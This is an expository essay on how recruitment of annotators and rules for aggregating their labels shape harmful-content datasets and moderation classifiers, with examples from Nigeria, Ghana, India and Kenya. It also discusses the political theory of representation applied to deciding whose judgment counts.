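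The Fulani's status as a vulnerable minority is as debatable as the Kikuyu's. Fulani families have long supplied many of northern Nigeria's emirs, and Muhammadu Buhari, the president from 2015 to 2023, was Fulani. But many Fulani herders are poor and have little influence on any government. In Ghana, the Fulani are a small group, and many people regard them as foreigners even if they were born there. An annotator who learned how much protection the Fulani need in one country could badly misjudge how much they need in the other.

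### Students in four cities

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest project of this kind to recruit through universities, and its dataset includes prompts about the Fulani in Nigeria and Ghana. The project worked with Bayero University in Kano, Nigeria, the University of Cape Coast in Ghana, and one university each in Mangalore and Phagwara, India. Students typed prompts into a website that returned 12 images from several image generators. They submitted any image they found harmful and labeled the kind of harm and the identity it targeted, producing 26,139 prompt-image pairs.

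The researchers count 524 contributors: 183 in Nigeria, 81 in Ghana and 260 in India. The true number is probably higher, because 58% of the records from Mangalore lack an ID. On average, a Ghanaian student submitted 81 pairs and a Nigerian student 28. Both African universities paid per prompt, so a few prolific students could strongly influence what counts as harmful in Ghana.

In India, the researchers deliberately avoided the biggest cities and chose one university in the north and one in the south to capture regional and linguistic differences. In Africa, they picked non-capital cities where they already had contacts. The Indian choice seems to have helped at least once, when a student in Mangalore noticed that a request for a bride in an Indian marriage produced only North Indian ceremonies. A student in Delhi might have thought this normal.

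By the same reasoning, Kano can't represent all of Nigeria. Most people in Kano, one of the country's largest cities, are Hausa-speaking Muslims. Students in Enugu, in the mainly Christian and Igbo southeast, would probably have named different harms, yet the paper labels the Kano results "Nigeria".

A university's location doesn't show where its students are from. The Phagwara prompts mention a stupa in Bihar, schools in Jharkhand and a goddess whose temple is in Andhra Pradesh, all far from Punjab. The students who wrote them may have grown up in those places or only heard of them, and the published results don't show which.

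Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that students are younger, better educated and probably more exposed to Western media than most people in their regions. The workshops and instructions were also in English. A Fulani student in Kano could take part, but a Fulani herder who travels with his cattle almost certainly couldn't, even though many of the stereotypes are about herders.

### What the students called harmful

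An outsider would be unlikely to think of some of the harms. In Ghana, students objected to an image of a man waving with his left hand, which is rude there, and to one of Ga fishermen at work on a Tuesday, when custom forbids fishing. A request for an image of an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery produced a white man operating on a sheep. At a workshop in Nigeria, participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft.

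Across the four sites, students chose "stereotypes and bias" most often. The Nigerian submissions included more hate and harassment, and more attacks on race or ethnicity, than the others. Only 0.3% of the submissions from Kano, about 15 in total, included a comment in the student's own words on why the image was harmful, compared with 21% in Ghana. The researchers therefore left Nigeria out of their analysis of new kinds of harm, which includes the Ga fishermen but not the views of students in Kano.

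Many prompts name a particular group. One from Nigeria asks for "A fulani crook in a forest", and one from Ghana asks for a Ga man drinking *akpeteshie*, a local spirit. A Fulani student might have written the first to expose a stereotype, or another student might have written it because he believed it. The paper doesn't report contributors' ethnicity, so readers can't tell which. The student who wrote the prompt also decided which images harmed the Fulani.

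Students can get another group's norms wrong, too. The paper's list of religious norm violations includes a prompt for a Bengali couple eating non-vegetarian food during Navratri, at Durga Puja. Many Hindus in northern India give up meat for Navratri, but Bengali Hindus traditionally eat fish and mutton for Durga Puja, which falls at the same time of year. If the student was applying the northern rule to Bengalis, this is amplified harm, and neither the university supervisors nor the researchers caught it.

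The supervisors, up to 15 lecturers at each university, gave the students daily guidance and validated their submissions, including the labels. This presumably removed a lot of careless work, but it also meant that a student's idea of harm had to make sense to a lecturer. The paper doesn't report how many submissions the supervisors rejected or why.

The research team, mostly at Google, also influenced the prompts by sending the supervisors monthly examples of what to encourage and discourage. One prompt it encouraged describes Fulani people in northern Ghana using a big toy gun to scare others away from their cattle. Students who followed that example would have written more prompts about armed Fulani, so the number of such prompts is a poor measure of how much the subject worries Ghanaians.

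### What each recruitment channel selects for

Professionals are another possible source of annotators. For *Amplifying Global Voices*, Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues (2026) worked with 213 subject experts, such as health workers and teachers, in six African countries. Together they wrote 10,044 questions in seven languages to test AI models. A nurse probably knows which vaccine rumors do damage locally, while a student or fact-checker might not.

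The table compares these channels with open online recruitment. The last two columns are mostly inferences from how annotators joined the projects, because none of the projects gave the same items to annotators from different channels.

| Channel | Example | Favors | Tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | Maronikolakis and colleagues | People who see extreme speech at work and know the politics behind it | Nearly everyone, since the profession is small |
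| University students | Rastogi and colleagues | Young people who read English and live near a partner campus | Older, rural and less educated people |
| Trained native speakers | Muhammad and colleagues | Fluent readers of the language | Target groups with a different mother tongue |
| Subject experts | Rashid and colleagues | People with professional knowledge of a topic | People who use services such as clinics and schools but don't run them |
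| Online crowds | Adversarial Nibbler | People with good internet access and time to spare | Most speakers of African languages |

Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier open challenge, used the same website as PLACES. An estimated 57% of its participants came from North America, and the breakdown doesn't list Africa. One person wrote much of the material that had no counterpart in PLACES. Online crowds therefore don't necessarily produce a wider range of views than a supervised group.

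Local recruitment mainly changed which parts of culture people tested, and didn't make cultural references more common. Rastogi and colleagues used a language model to count the references, and found at least one in 74% of the prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, an open challenge, and 58% of the PLACES prompts, which local students wrote. The Adversarial Nibbler prompts referred heavily to art, while the students wrote more about food, ritual, places and social life.

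Recruiting activists, as the Uli team did in India, would add people with direct experience of abuse, but activists are also a small and politically engaged group. Combining recruitment channels would help only if they miss different groups of people. Fact-checkers, students, teachers and activists have nearly all had more schooling than most people in their countries, so a pool drawn from all four could still contain no herders.

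A comparison in Kenya could measure how much it matters how annotators are recruited. Researchers could give the same few hundred posts to fact-checkers, students and people recruited in markets or through local radio, with enough Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Luo and members of smaller groups in each pool to compare the groups. They would have to ask about ethnicity, which many Kenyans have good reason to keep to themselves around an election. Before showing any posts, they should also ask each annotator which groups count as minorities, so that they can report disagreements like the one between the two fact-checkers.

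## From votes to a label, and from the label to a model

Suppose the Kenyan comparison went ahead and found that one small ethnic group considers a post dangerous while most other Kenyans consider it harmless. The researchers would still need an aggregation rule to turn those judgments into one label. The usual rule is majority vote, which tends to discard the small group's view even when the annotators are perfectly representative of the country.

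### Five votes on one post

In a hypothetical country, a minority makes up 15% of the population. Someone posts an insult that many people outside the minority don't recognize, so 90% of the minority and 30% of the majority would call the post harmful. A researcher picks five annotators at random and labels the post by majority vote.

The chance that all five come from the majority is 0.85 to the fifth power, or 44%. The table shows how the label depends on who is in the pool.

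| Minority annotators among the five | How often this happens | Chance of a "harmful" label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 16% |
| One | 39% | 32% |
| Two | 14% | 57% |
| Three or more | 3% | 86% |

Overall, the post gets a "harmful" label about 30% of the time. One minority annotator doubles the chance of that label but is still usually outvoted.

A larger sample makes things worse for the minority. Across the whole country, support for the "harmful" label is 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.30, or 39%, which is short of a majority. The chance that a majority vote produces that label drops to about 13% with 25 random annotators and about 1% with 101. Five annotators choose "harmful" more often only because small samples reflect national opinion less accurately. A large representative pool therefore accurately measures what most people in the country think, but that may be the wrong thing to measure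 for an insult that most people don't recognize.

The makeup of the pool matters much more than its size. Five annotators from the majority would label the post harmful 16% of the time, while five from the minority would do so 99% of the time. In a large mixed pool, "harmful" would become the more likely label only if the minority held more than a third of the places, which is over twice its share of the population.

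These numbers are invented, and the 60-point gap is larger than most differences researchers have measured. If 45% of the majority had recognized the insult, overall support would have been about 52%, and a large representative pool would have agreed with the minority. The same arithmetic can also produce amplified harm. If 10% of the minority and 60% of the majority object to a friendly use of a reclaimed word, overall support for "harmful" is 52.5%, and a large pool will overrule 90% of the minority.

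### Finding the posts that divide groups

A majority label doesn't show that a group disagreed with it, so a developer can't tell which labels to recheck. Saakyan and colleagues devised a cultural sensitivity score for this, which estimates the probability that most people in one group would call an item harmful while most people in every other group would call it harmless. They group countries into four quadrants using the two value scales described earlier.

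They start by counting how many annotators in each quadrant judged the item and how many called it harmful. On a rating scale, anything above the lowest grade usually counts as harmful. They ignore any quadrant with fewer than three annotators. They also ignore a quadrant if all its annotators share a gender or age group, because its votes might reflect gender or age. They apply the same check to ethnicity where the data allow.

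A handful of votes is only a rough guide to what a whole quadrant thinks. Saakyan and colleagues therefore begin by treating every possible level of support, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely, and then update on the votes. If *k* of *n* annotators called the item harmful, the result is a probability curve known as a beta distribution:

support in the quadrant ~ Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*)

The curve narrows as votes accumulate. H, calculated from this curve, is the probability that more than half of the quadrant would call the item harmful.

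For the post about the Catholic Church, all five annotators from traditional, self-expressive countries voted "harmful". That gives Beta(6, 1), and H is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 0.984. None of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did, which gives Beta(1, 9) and an H of 0.5⁹, or 0.002. The last step combines the groups:

score for a group = its own H × (1 − H) for each of the other groups

If only these two groups count, the score for the traditional group is 0.984 × 0.998, or about 0.98. An item is "culturally sensitive" if exactly one group scores above 0.5. Eleven of 15 annotators in one quadrant called the post about Uganda harmful, as did one of five in another. The post gets 0.86 by the same method.

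The score depends on which other groups took part. If a third quadrant had split two to two on the Catholic Church post, its H would have been 0.5. The score would have fallen to 0.49, just under the threshold, though the first two groups would still have disagreed completely.

Saakyan and colleagues found that roughly 10% of items were culturally sensitive in most of the datasets they could check. The rate ranged from 3.0% in Severity to 13.9% in DIVE. In D3, 485 of 4,453 items qualified, and in 289 of those only annotators from the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant saw harm. A pool without annotators from that quadrant would probably have labeled those items harmless. Stricter thresholds reduce the average rate to 3.4% for a score above 0.7 and 0.4% for a score above 0.9.

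The 10% figure is probably too high, because the score doesn't correct for chance. Suppose two groups of five annotators don't differ, and each annotator has a 40% chance of calling an item harmful. Chance alone would push one group's score above 0.5 on about 27% of items, for example when four people in one group and two in the other vote "harmful". With a threshold of 0.7, this would happen on about 6% of items, so the 3% estimate is easier to trust. But neither figure includes items that only one group considers harmless, so the score misses most amplified harm.

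Researchers could also apply the score to groups inside one country. In an invented example, five Copts and twenty Muslims in Egypt judge the earlier joke about Copts. All five Copts and six of the Muslims call it harmful, so a majority vote labels it harmless by 14 to 11. H is 0.98 for the Copts and 0.04 for the Muslims. The Copts' score is 0.95, so the developer would know to review the label.

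The method would need two changes to work well within a country. If ethnicity defines the groups, researchers would have to drop the check for a mix of ethnicities, since every group would fail it. The bigger problem is the rule that only one group may see harm. If all five Dalit annotators and all five Adivasi annotators called a post harmful, each group's score would be multiplied by the other's 1 − H, which is 0.016. Both scores would be close to zero, and the post would pass as uncontroversial because two minorities found it harmful instead of one. Comparing each minority separately with the majority would fix this. Researchers would also have to record which group each annotator belongs to, which few of the datasets described so far do.

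### Keeping the disagreement in the label

Soft labels avoid the vote. With enough annotators, the post in the first example would get a label of 39% harmful, and a model could learn that people disagree about it.

A soft label of 39% doesn't show which annotators found the post harmful. A post that 39% of every group finds harmful gets the same label as one that 90% of the minority and 30% of the majority find harmful. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Jury Learning*, arguing that a developer who has to act on a disagreement usually needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people do.

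A platform also has to leave a post up or take it down, so somebody must choose a cutoff. A 35% cutoff would catch the insult in the example, but also every post that 35% of the country dislikes for any other reason. And a soft label from five annotators is imprecise. If true support is 39%, the share among five random people will typically be off by about 20 percentage points.

Soft labels might still help a model handle disputed posts. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo tested this in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), using HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labeled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained three versions of BERT, an older language model often used for classification. One version learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third learned to predict each of 106 annotators' labels separately, then averaged those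 predictions.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate predictions, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Confidence when wrong on posts split between hate and offensive | 71% | 65% | 50% |

About half of the test posts were disputed. On those posts, soft labels didn't change accuracy, and separate predictions lowered it. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the problem during training and have to change how they collect labels.

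That conclusion may be right, but this test puts soft labels at a disadvantage. It measures accuracy against the majority label, which on a disputed post often depends on a single vote. Three other annotators might well have chosen differently, so even a model that predicted the disagreement perfectly would often be marked wrong. The drop in confidence may matter more. A model that is less confident when it is wrong is safer to use, because a platform can send its low-confidence predictions to human reviewers.

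Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement. The annotators had highlighted the words that led them to each label. On posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the average overlap in highlighted words was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who agreed, where 1 means identical words. Annotators who disagreed had apparently noticed the same things but differed on whether they amounted to hate speech. But two people can highlight the same word when only one of them knows its history. HateXplain doesn't record who its annotators were, so nobody can check whether the outvoted ones tended to belong to the groups under attack.

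Keeping a separate label for each group is more informative. The example post would then have two labels, 90% harmful for the minority and 30% for the majority, and a developer could see where the groups disagreed.

This takes many more annotators. Five people from each of five groups means 25 judgments per item, and five people are still few for a divided group. If 60% of a group finds a post harmful, a majority of three of its members will say so only 65% of the time, and a majority of five only 68%. Many people also belong to more than one group, so a Dalit Christian woman's vote could count toward three labels. Members of targeted groups have to read a great deal of abuse about themselves, which Muhumuza and colleagues warn can do psychological harm, especially when the pay is poor. And the developer still has to decide which group's label should prevail when the labels conflict.

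### Predicting the target group's view

Fleisig and colleagues designed a system to get more information from the few target-group members in an ordinary annotator pool. It uses the model described earlier to predict an individual's rating of a text, here from demographics and answers to a short survey about life online. A second model identifies the groups the text might harm. The system then predicts the ratings of annotators who belong to those groups, and a developer can flag the text if these predicted ratings differ from the majority's.

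In the example, the system would detect that the insult is about the minority and predict only minority annotators' ratings, so the majority's 85% share of the population would no longer determine the label.

The researchers trained the system on about 98,000 American comments, each rated by five people. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of the target group's average rating were off by 0.59 points. A model given only the text, and trained to predict the average rating of all annotators, was off by 0.76. The system also better predicted how much members of the target group disagreed with one another. Part of its advantage comes from information about who the annotators were, which the simpler model didn't have. That advantage is fair for this purpose, since the developer would choose whose ratings to predict.

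The part of the system that identifies the target is the weaker half. On 100 comments that the researchers labeled by hand, it identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. When it missed a group, the text was most often about race or religion. If it identifies the wrong group, the system will predict the reaction of people the comment doesn't target.

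This could be a serious weakness in India, where it is hard to identify the target group of a comment that hints at caste through a surname or a diet. The error rates were measured on American comments, in which people often name the group they are insulting, so the rates for coded caste abuse are probably higher. Fleisig and colleagues also note that the approach struggles when a text sets two groups against each other, such as a claim that members of one group attack members of another. Many of the posts that matter most in Kenya or Nigeria are of this kind.

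### Choosing a jury

In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues propose, the developer specifies the makeup of a panel of voters, such as six women and six men divided equally among four racial groups. For each new comment, the system picks annotators from the dataset who match that makeup and predicts how each would vote. It repeats this with many such panels and reports the typical result.

The underlying model learns each annotator's habits from their labels, much as a film website learns a customer's taste, so a developer can change the jury without collecting new labels. They could put more religious annotators on the jury for comments about religion, or find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

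Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-white people was 2.9 times as large in these juries as in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as large. Replacing the dataset's implicit majority with these juries changed 14% of the classifications. Their system also predicted individual jurors' ratings better than a standard model did, with an average error of 0.62 points instead of 1.05.

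The 14% figure shows that the choice of annotators affects the output, but not that the new classifications were better. Testing that would require first settling whose judgment is correct.

In the numerical example, if two of the twelve jurors are from the minority, roughly their share of the population, an average of 40% of the jury would call the post harmful. With four minority jurors the average is 50%, and with six it's 60%. The developer who assigns the seats therefore effectively chooses the label for this kind of post. That choice is at least visible, whereas under an ordinary majority vote the recruitment platform makes it and nobody records it.

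Juries can't make up for bad recruitment, because the system can seat only people whose labels are in the dataset. A developer using the *HATEDAY* data from India couldn't ask for three Dalit jurors, because the data has only three annotators and doesn't report their castes. If a dataset contains a single Dalit annotator, the system could fill every Dalit seat with predictions based on that one person. Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't test juries on HateXplain because it has no demographic information.

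Whoever designs the jury also has to know which groups a post concerns. Fleisig and colleagues give this as a reason to identify the target automatically. Neither approach would have settled whether the Kikuyu should sit on a Kenyan jury as a minority or as part of the ruling majority.

### What classifiers learn from the labels

A developer who keeps every individual vote may still end up with a model that predicts only the majority view. Classifiers are usually trained to make as few mistakes as possible. Gordon and colleagues point out that, without data on who cast each vote, a classifier does this by predicting the most common answer. For the example post, 61% of the votes were "harmless", so the classifier will learn to predict that label.

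Suvarna and colleagues measured how closely existing moderation tools match the views of targeted groups. They took 669 posts from *ModelCitizens* and treated the labels from in-group annotators as correct. Three widely used tools had an average accuracy of 63.6%. Perspective API scored 58.6%, OpenAI's moderation tool 63.6%, and Meta's Llama Guard 68.7%.

Those scores are worse than they look because about 40% of the posts in *ModelCitizens* count as toxic. If the test posts are similar, a program that labeled every post harmless would score around 60%. Accuracy also varied between groups. OpenAI's tool matched in-group annotators on 73.8% of posts about women but only 53.5% of posts about Black people, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

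The researchers then trained Llama 3.1, a small openly available language model, on in-group labels for the other 6,153 posts. Its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 75.2%. The best general-purpose chat model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 69.7% without such training. Accuracy improved for all eight groups, by 18 percentage points for posts about LGBTQ people but only 5 for posts about Jews.

Most of the gain came from training on this kind of post, regardless of who labeled it, so the result supports in-group labels less strongly than it seems to. Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same model on out-group annotators' labels and on the majority vote of all annotators.

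| Labels used for training | Accuracy against in-group labels |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Out-group annotators | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of both groups | 74.9% |
| In-group annotators | 75.2% |

Out-group labels alone produced 8 of the 10.9 points. Replacing them with in-group labels added 2.9 points, or about 19 of the 669 test posts. Suvarna and colleagues say the combined vote dilutes the in-group's signal, but its results differed from those of in-group labels by only about two posts, which is too small a difference to support that claim and could easily be chance.

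These small differences make sense, because in-group and out-group annotators agreed on 72.5% of the posts. In *ModelCitizens*, the in-group also supplied half of the votes on every post. In a pool that mirrored the country, a group that makes up 2% of the population would supply 2% of the votes, and a combined label would reflect its view much less. So the result suggests that a mixed pool works about as well as an in-group one when the target group supplies half the votes, but it provides little evidence about ordinary pools.

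Noise in the test labels probably hides some of the benefit too. Each in-group label comes from three people, and by the rough estimate given earlier, a second panel of three from the same group would match the first on only about 74% to 82% of these posts. The trained model's 75.2% is within that range, so this test may not be able to distinguish a good model from a better one.

### Models as stand-ins for missing annotators

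Most of the evidence suggests that models imitate groups poorly, so asking a chat model to answer as a Dalit or a Copt is probably a poor substitute for recruiting annotators from those groups.

Giorgi and colleagues had a language model called Solar redo all of the roughly 136,000 labels in their collection, each time telling it to play an annotator with the same age, race, religion and other traits as the person who gave the original label. Among the human annotators, 46% of the possible pairings of an annotator trait with a target trait showed a detectable difference in labeling. Only 3.3% did in Solar's labels, because the model gave nearly the same answer whichever annotator it was told to play.

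Where the humans and Solar both showed a difference, the two differences were unrelated in direction and strength (a correlation of −0.1 across 36 pairings). One of the few matches was that men, both real and simulated, saw more hate in posts about gay people than others did. Solar and the other three models tested are small and several generations old, so current models might do better.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested how well 23 openly available models could predict how offensive, polite or intimate Americans had found various texts. It compared the distribution of each model's answers with the group's by measuring how much of one would have to move, and how far along the five-point scale, to match the other. This is stricter than comparing averages, because a group split evenly between the two ends of the scale has the same average as one that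 agrees on the middle.

Without instructions about whose view to take, the models gave answers closest to those of white and college-educated annotators. Telling them to answer as a member of a particular group moved their answers closer to the real answers of majority groups but further from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, and combining two traits made it worse. A developer who used this method to fill gaps in an annotator pool would therefore get the worst results for the people missing from it.

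In one of their examples, a commenter hopes that courts will strike down certain laws and that men will stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When asked to answer as a woman, a large Llama model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". It seems to have given women the single opinion a reader might expect and missed the view of the woman who was offended. Four people are too few to show what women in general think, but a model could also miss the view of a Muslim who doesn't mind a joke about Muslims.

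Most of this research concerns Americans. Disagreement between countries seems no easier for models to reproduce. Saakyan and colleagues had four models predict whether each quadrant of countries would call an item harmful. They trained two on the quadrants' own labels and prompted the other two, both small commercial models, to play annotators from each quadrant. On D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants, none reliably beat a program that called everything harmful. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with annotators from several regions. On three of its four datasets, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. These models would probably work worst for developers who have no Kenyan or Nigerian annotators and so have the most reason to want a substitute.

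However, there is good evidence that models can estimate a group's judgments. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 comments toxic, rather than asking them to play a member of a group. They compared the answers with the judgments of at least 50 Americans from each group. For women, a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. The models were also more accurate than individual people asked to make the same estimate, including members of the group.

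This is less surprising than it sounds, because one person's vote is a very noisy measure of a group's opinion. If a share *p* of the group finds a comment toxic, the average of *k* members' votes has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*. Suppose a model's estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points, for a squared error of 0.04. Matching that accuracy takes about six members' votes when the group is evenly divided, but only two or three when 90% of the group agrees. Models therefore help least when a group is nearly unanimous, as the minority was in the example at the start.

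Amin and colleagues also found that, in a dataset of chatbot conversations, a model's errors grew as the groups became more specific and were generally larger for less common racial groups. People were significantly better than most models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently, which is the skill a developer needs to catch a label that a minority would dispute. The researchers add that communities may have a right to take part in some decisions even when a model could predict their answer.

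The favorable and unfavorable results are compatible, because estimating the average view of American women is much easier than reproducing the full range of opinion in a small group. Women are also among the easiest annotators to recruit. Fulani herders have written very little of the text that models learn from, so a model's estimate of their views would probably be a guess based on what other people say about them. Checking that guess would require many Fulani annotators, and a developer who had them would need the model less.

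A more modest use of a model is to pick out items that people from different backgrounds should review. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to distinguish culturally sensitive items in D3 from items that every quadrant called safe. The better one got an F1 score of 0.72, which combines the share of sensitive items that a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. This is a small improvement over the 0.67 that a program would have scored by flagging everything, since half of the test items were sensitive.

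A model that scores 0.72 could still save some work. It might, for example, flag 75% of the sensitive items and 34% of the safe ones. If a developer had 1,000 items, of which 109 were sensitive (the rate in D3), the model would flag about 385, including 82 of the sensitive ones. The developer could then pay a diverse pool to judge 385 items instead of 1,000, but would miss 27 that somebody would have found harmful.

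Even this use depends on having recruited widely at least once. When the researchers tested models trained on D3 on sensitive items from CREHate and DICES-990, the models did no better than a program that flagged everything. A developer moving to a new country or a new kind of content would therefore need new labels from the relevant groups before a model could help find the posts those groups disagree about.

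## Who should have the deciding voice

A developer who keeps a separate label for each group can see where the groups disagree, but the platform still has to leave each post up or take it down. The final say could go to a representative sample of the public, the group the post targets, or people with tested knowledge of the subject, such as fact-checkers and activists.

### Two invented posts

A newspaper in India publishes a photograph of a Dalit woman who has just become a judge, and a reader comments that the courthouse will be spotless now. Most people take this as a hope that she will clean up corruption. Most Dalits recognize a reference to the sweeping and sanitation work that higher castes forced on their ancestors. Suppose 80% of Dalits and 20% of everyone else call the comment harmful. Dalits were about a sixth of India's population in the 2011 census, so about 30% of the country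 would call it harmful.

Suppose a Muslim novelist in India posts that a famous Hindu epic treats its heroine cruelly. Thousands of Hindus report the post as an insult to their religion, although some Hindu feminists have made the same criticism. If 65% of Hindus and 10% of other Indians call the post harmful, then 54% of the country does, because Hindus are about 80% of the population.

A simple public vote would therefore leave up the comment about the judge and take down the novelist's post.

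### What makes someone a representative

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) distinguishes several meanings of representation. Citizens may have authorized someone to act for them, or may be able to remove that person from office. A representative may resemble the people represented, which political theorists call descriptive representation. People may accept someone, such as a monarch, as a symbol of them. A representative may also act in people's interests without resembling them.

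Nobody elects annotators, and the people they represent can't dismiss them. A sample of the public at least resembles the country, and annotators from the target group resemble that group. A fact-checker may resemble neither, and can then claim only to serve people's interests.

Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, argued that having representatives who resemble the group is worth its drawbacks in four situations: when members of the group distrust outsiders too much to communicate well with them, when an issue is so new that parties have no settled positions on it, when other people once treated the group as unfit to rule, and when its members don't regard the institution as legitimate. All four could plausibly apply to Dalits. A newly coined caste insult, for example, is an issue on which nobody has a settled position.

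Her argument depends on distinguishing two jobs of a legislature. When it counts votes, each interest should carry weight in proportion to its numbers, and an outsider who fears losing the next election can cast the right vote. When it deliberates, it needs someone who will raise facts that others have missed. In 1993, Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black member of the US Senate, objected to an amendment renewing a patent on a design that featured the Confederate flag, and persuaded enough senators to change their votes that the amendment was defeated.

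Most harm labeling has no such debate. Annotators work alone, so a Dalit annotator who recognizes the remark about the courthouse can't explain it to the others. If the senators had voted without debating, Moseley-Braun would almost certainly have lost. A minority annotator who casts one vote among many therefore provides little of the benefit that Mansbridge values most. But outsiders who label posts don't face an election, so they lack the incentive that might make a senator protect a group he doesn't belong to. So when votes are counted, resemblance matters more for annotators than for legislators.

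### A sample of the public

Chakraborti and colleagues note that each platform now builds its own training data for a region, using its own definitions of harm, and that outsiders can't inspect the labels. They propose a shared dataset labeled by a sample of the public, so that people would know where the labels came from and could compare platforms' classifiers on the same test. The proposal covers political content, and the law would override the public's vote.

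Equality is also a good argument for a public vote. Everyone who uses a platform may have a post removed or have to read an abusive one, so everyone has some claim to a say. With a public vote, the developer also doesn't have to decide who counts as a target or an expert, a decision the developer could easily manipulate.

The researchers call this approach accountable, but its accountability comes mostly from openness. The public can't dismiss the people in the sample, and those people don't control how a platform uses their labels. Chasalow and Levy describe a similar gap in the opinion polls of the 1930s. George Gallup promoted his polls as restoring the "voice of the common man", but they also served businesses, newspapers and political parties. Letting annotators skip tweets, as the Indian pilot did with the newer ones, could also weaken the claim to represent the public. In a full-scale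 version, the people who chose to label the novelist's post might be mostly those it had offended.

The more serious objection is that a public vote can repeatedly overrule the same small groups. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* acknowledged in 2022 that training moderation classifiers on unweighted majority labels may mute marginalized people's opinions. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, measured the problem using 501,540 ratings of online comments by 16,221 Americans, who had judged how toxic each comment was and whether it should be removed. The researchers drew simulated teams of 20 moderators, let one randomly chosen member who had rated a comment decide whether to remove it, and calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group these decisions removed.

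When moderation teams matched the US population or one of three other real populations, they removed 9% to 11% of the toxicity perceived by lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) people and 14% to 18% of that perceived by everyone else. Black users got the least protection of any racial group. The gap for LGB users closed only when LGB people made up about 40% of the moderators. When five moderators voted on each comment, LGB people had to make up about 70% of the moderators to close that gap, and Black people had to make up about 60% for Black users to get the same protection as white users.

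These thresholds are rough. About five people rated each comment, so an LGB moderator may often have been its only LGB rater. Removing comments they disliked would then almost automatically reduce the toxicity perceived by the group. This overlap between moderators and raters should matter much less in the five-person votes, where a model predicted most of the judgments, but those results depend on the model's accuracy. The finding that proportional representation doesn't guarantee equal protection seems more reliable than any particular threshold.

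A defender of the public vote could reply that minorities need protection as speakers, too. The proposal to moderate more leniently when annotators disagree might protect the novelist, since a vote of 54% to 46% is nearly even. But it could also leave the comment about the judge up, even if 60% of people came to call it harmful.

The law does not reliably correct the vote in a minority's favor either. India's ban on publicly humiliating members of Scheduled Castes might cover the comment about the judge. But Indian law also punishes deliberate and malicious insults to religion, and the novelist's critics would surely cite that provision.

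### The target group

Suvarna and colleagues treat the in-group's labels as the gold standard for toxicity. The argument is that members of the target group are more likely to recognize an insult, and they have to live with its effects. They can also correct outsiders who see too much harm, as with reclaimed words. For the comment about the judge, this approach gives the answer that the public vote misses.

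But members of a group disagree. In the example, a fifth of Dalits don't call the comment harmful, and the activists who labeled posts for Uli agreed least about abuse aimed at people like themselves. Mansbridge thinks the greatest drawback of choosing representatives by group is "essentialism", the assumption that all members of a group share an essential nature. This assumption can also hide who dominates the group. She notes that feminist organizations appealing to "sisterhood" mostly reflected the concerns of white middle-class women. When an Illinois commission on women's status debated a sexual assault law, only one of its 16 members was a Black woman. The law shifted the burden of proof about consent to the accused, which raised particular concerns for Black women because of the history of lynching and racism in policing.

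A panel of Dalit men could cause the same problem. They might recognize the caste insult in a comment about the judge but overlook a sexual one. And if a Dalit political organization supplied the annotators, its leaders might choose people who agreed with them.

Dropping group representation doesn't solve this, because the usual alternative is a panel dominated by the majority. *Reevaluating the Contingent Yes*, an introduction to later essays on Mansbridge's argument, describes the same dilemma for women in politics, where scholars have to avoid both treating women as all alike and reinforcing male dominance. Mansbridge proposes including enough members of a group to show its internal disagreements. Members may also be more willing to voice an unpopular view when others from their group are present. In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, she welcomes work that emphasizes shared experience over visible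 characteristics. For the judge, that might mean recruiting Dalit women who have worked in professions where few colleagues are Dalit, as well as women whose families still do sanitation work.

A harder problem is that the target can also be a majority. If the target group is whichever group a post is about, Hindus decide whether the novelist may criticize a Hindu epic, and 65% of them call the post harmful.

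Mansbridge offers three questions for deciding which groups should get extra representation in a legislature. Does the existing process give the group fewer seats than one would expect from its size? Do its members consider themselves able to represent themselves? Have dominant groups ever deliberately made it difficult or illegal for its members to do so? A group is a good candidate if the answer to all three is yes.

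These questions separate the two cases fairly well when applied to annotator pools. Dalits have a strong claim, but few datasets record caste, so it's often impossible to show that a particular pool has too few of them. Hindus in India don't have a strong claim, because they already dominate most Indian pools. Hindus in Bangladesh might well qualify, which is a reason to apply the test separately in each country. Even a country may be too coarse a unit, since a group that governs a country can be a vulnerable minority in one district, as the Kikuyu were in parts of Kenya's Rift Valley.

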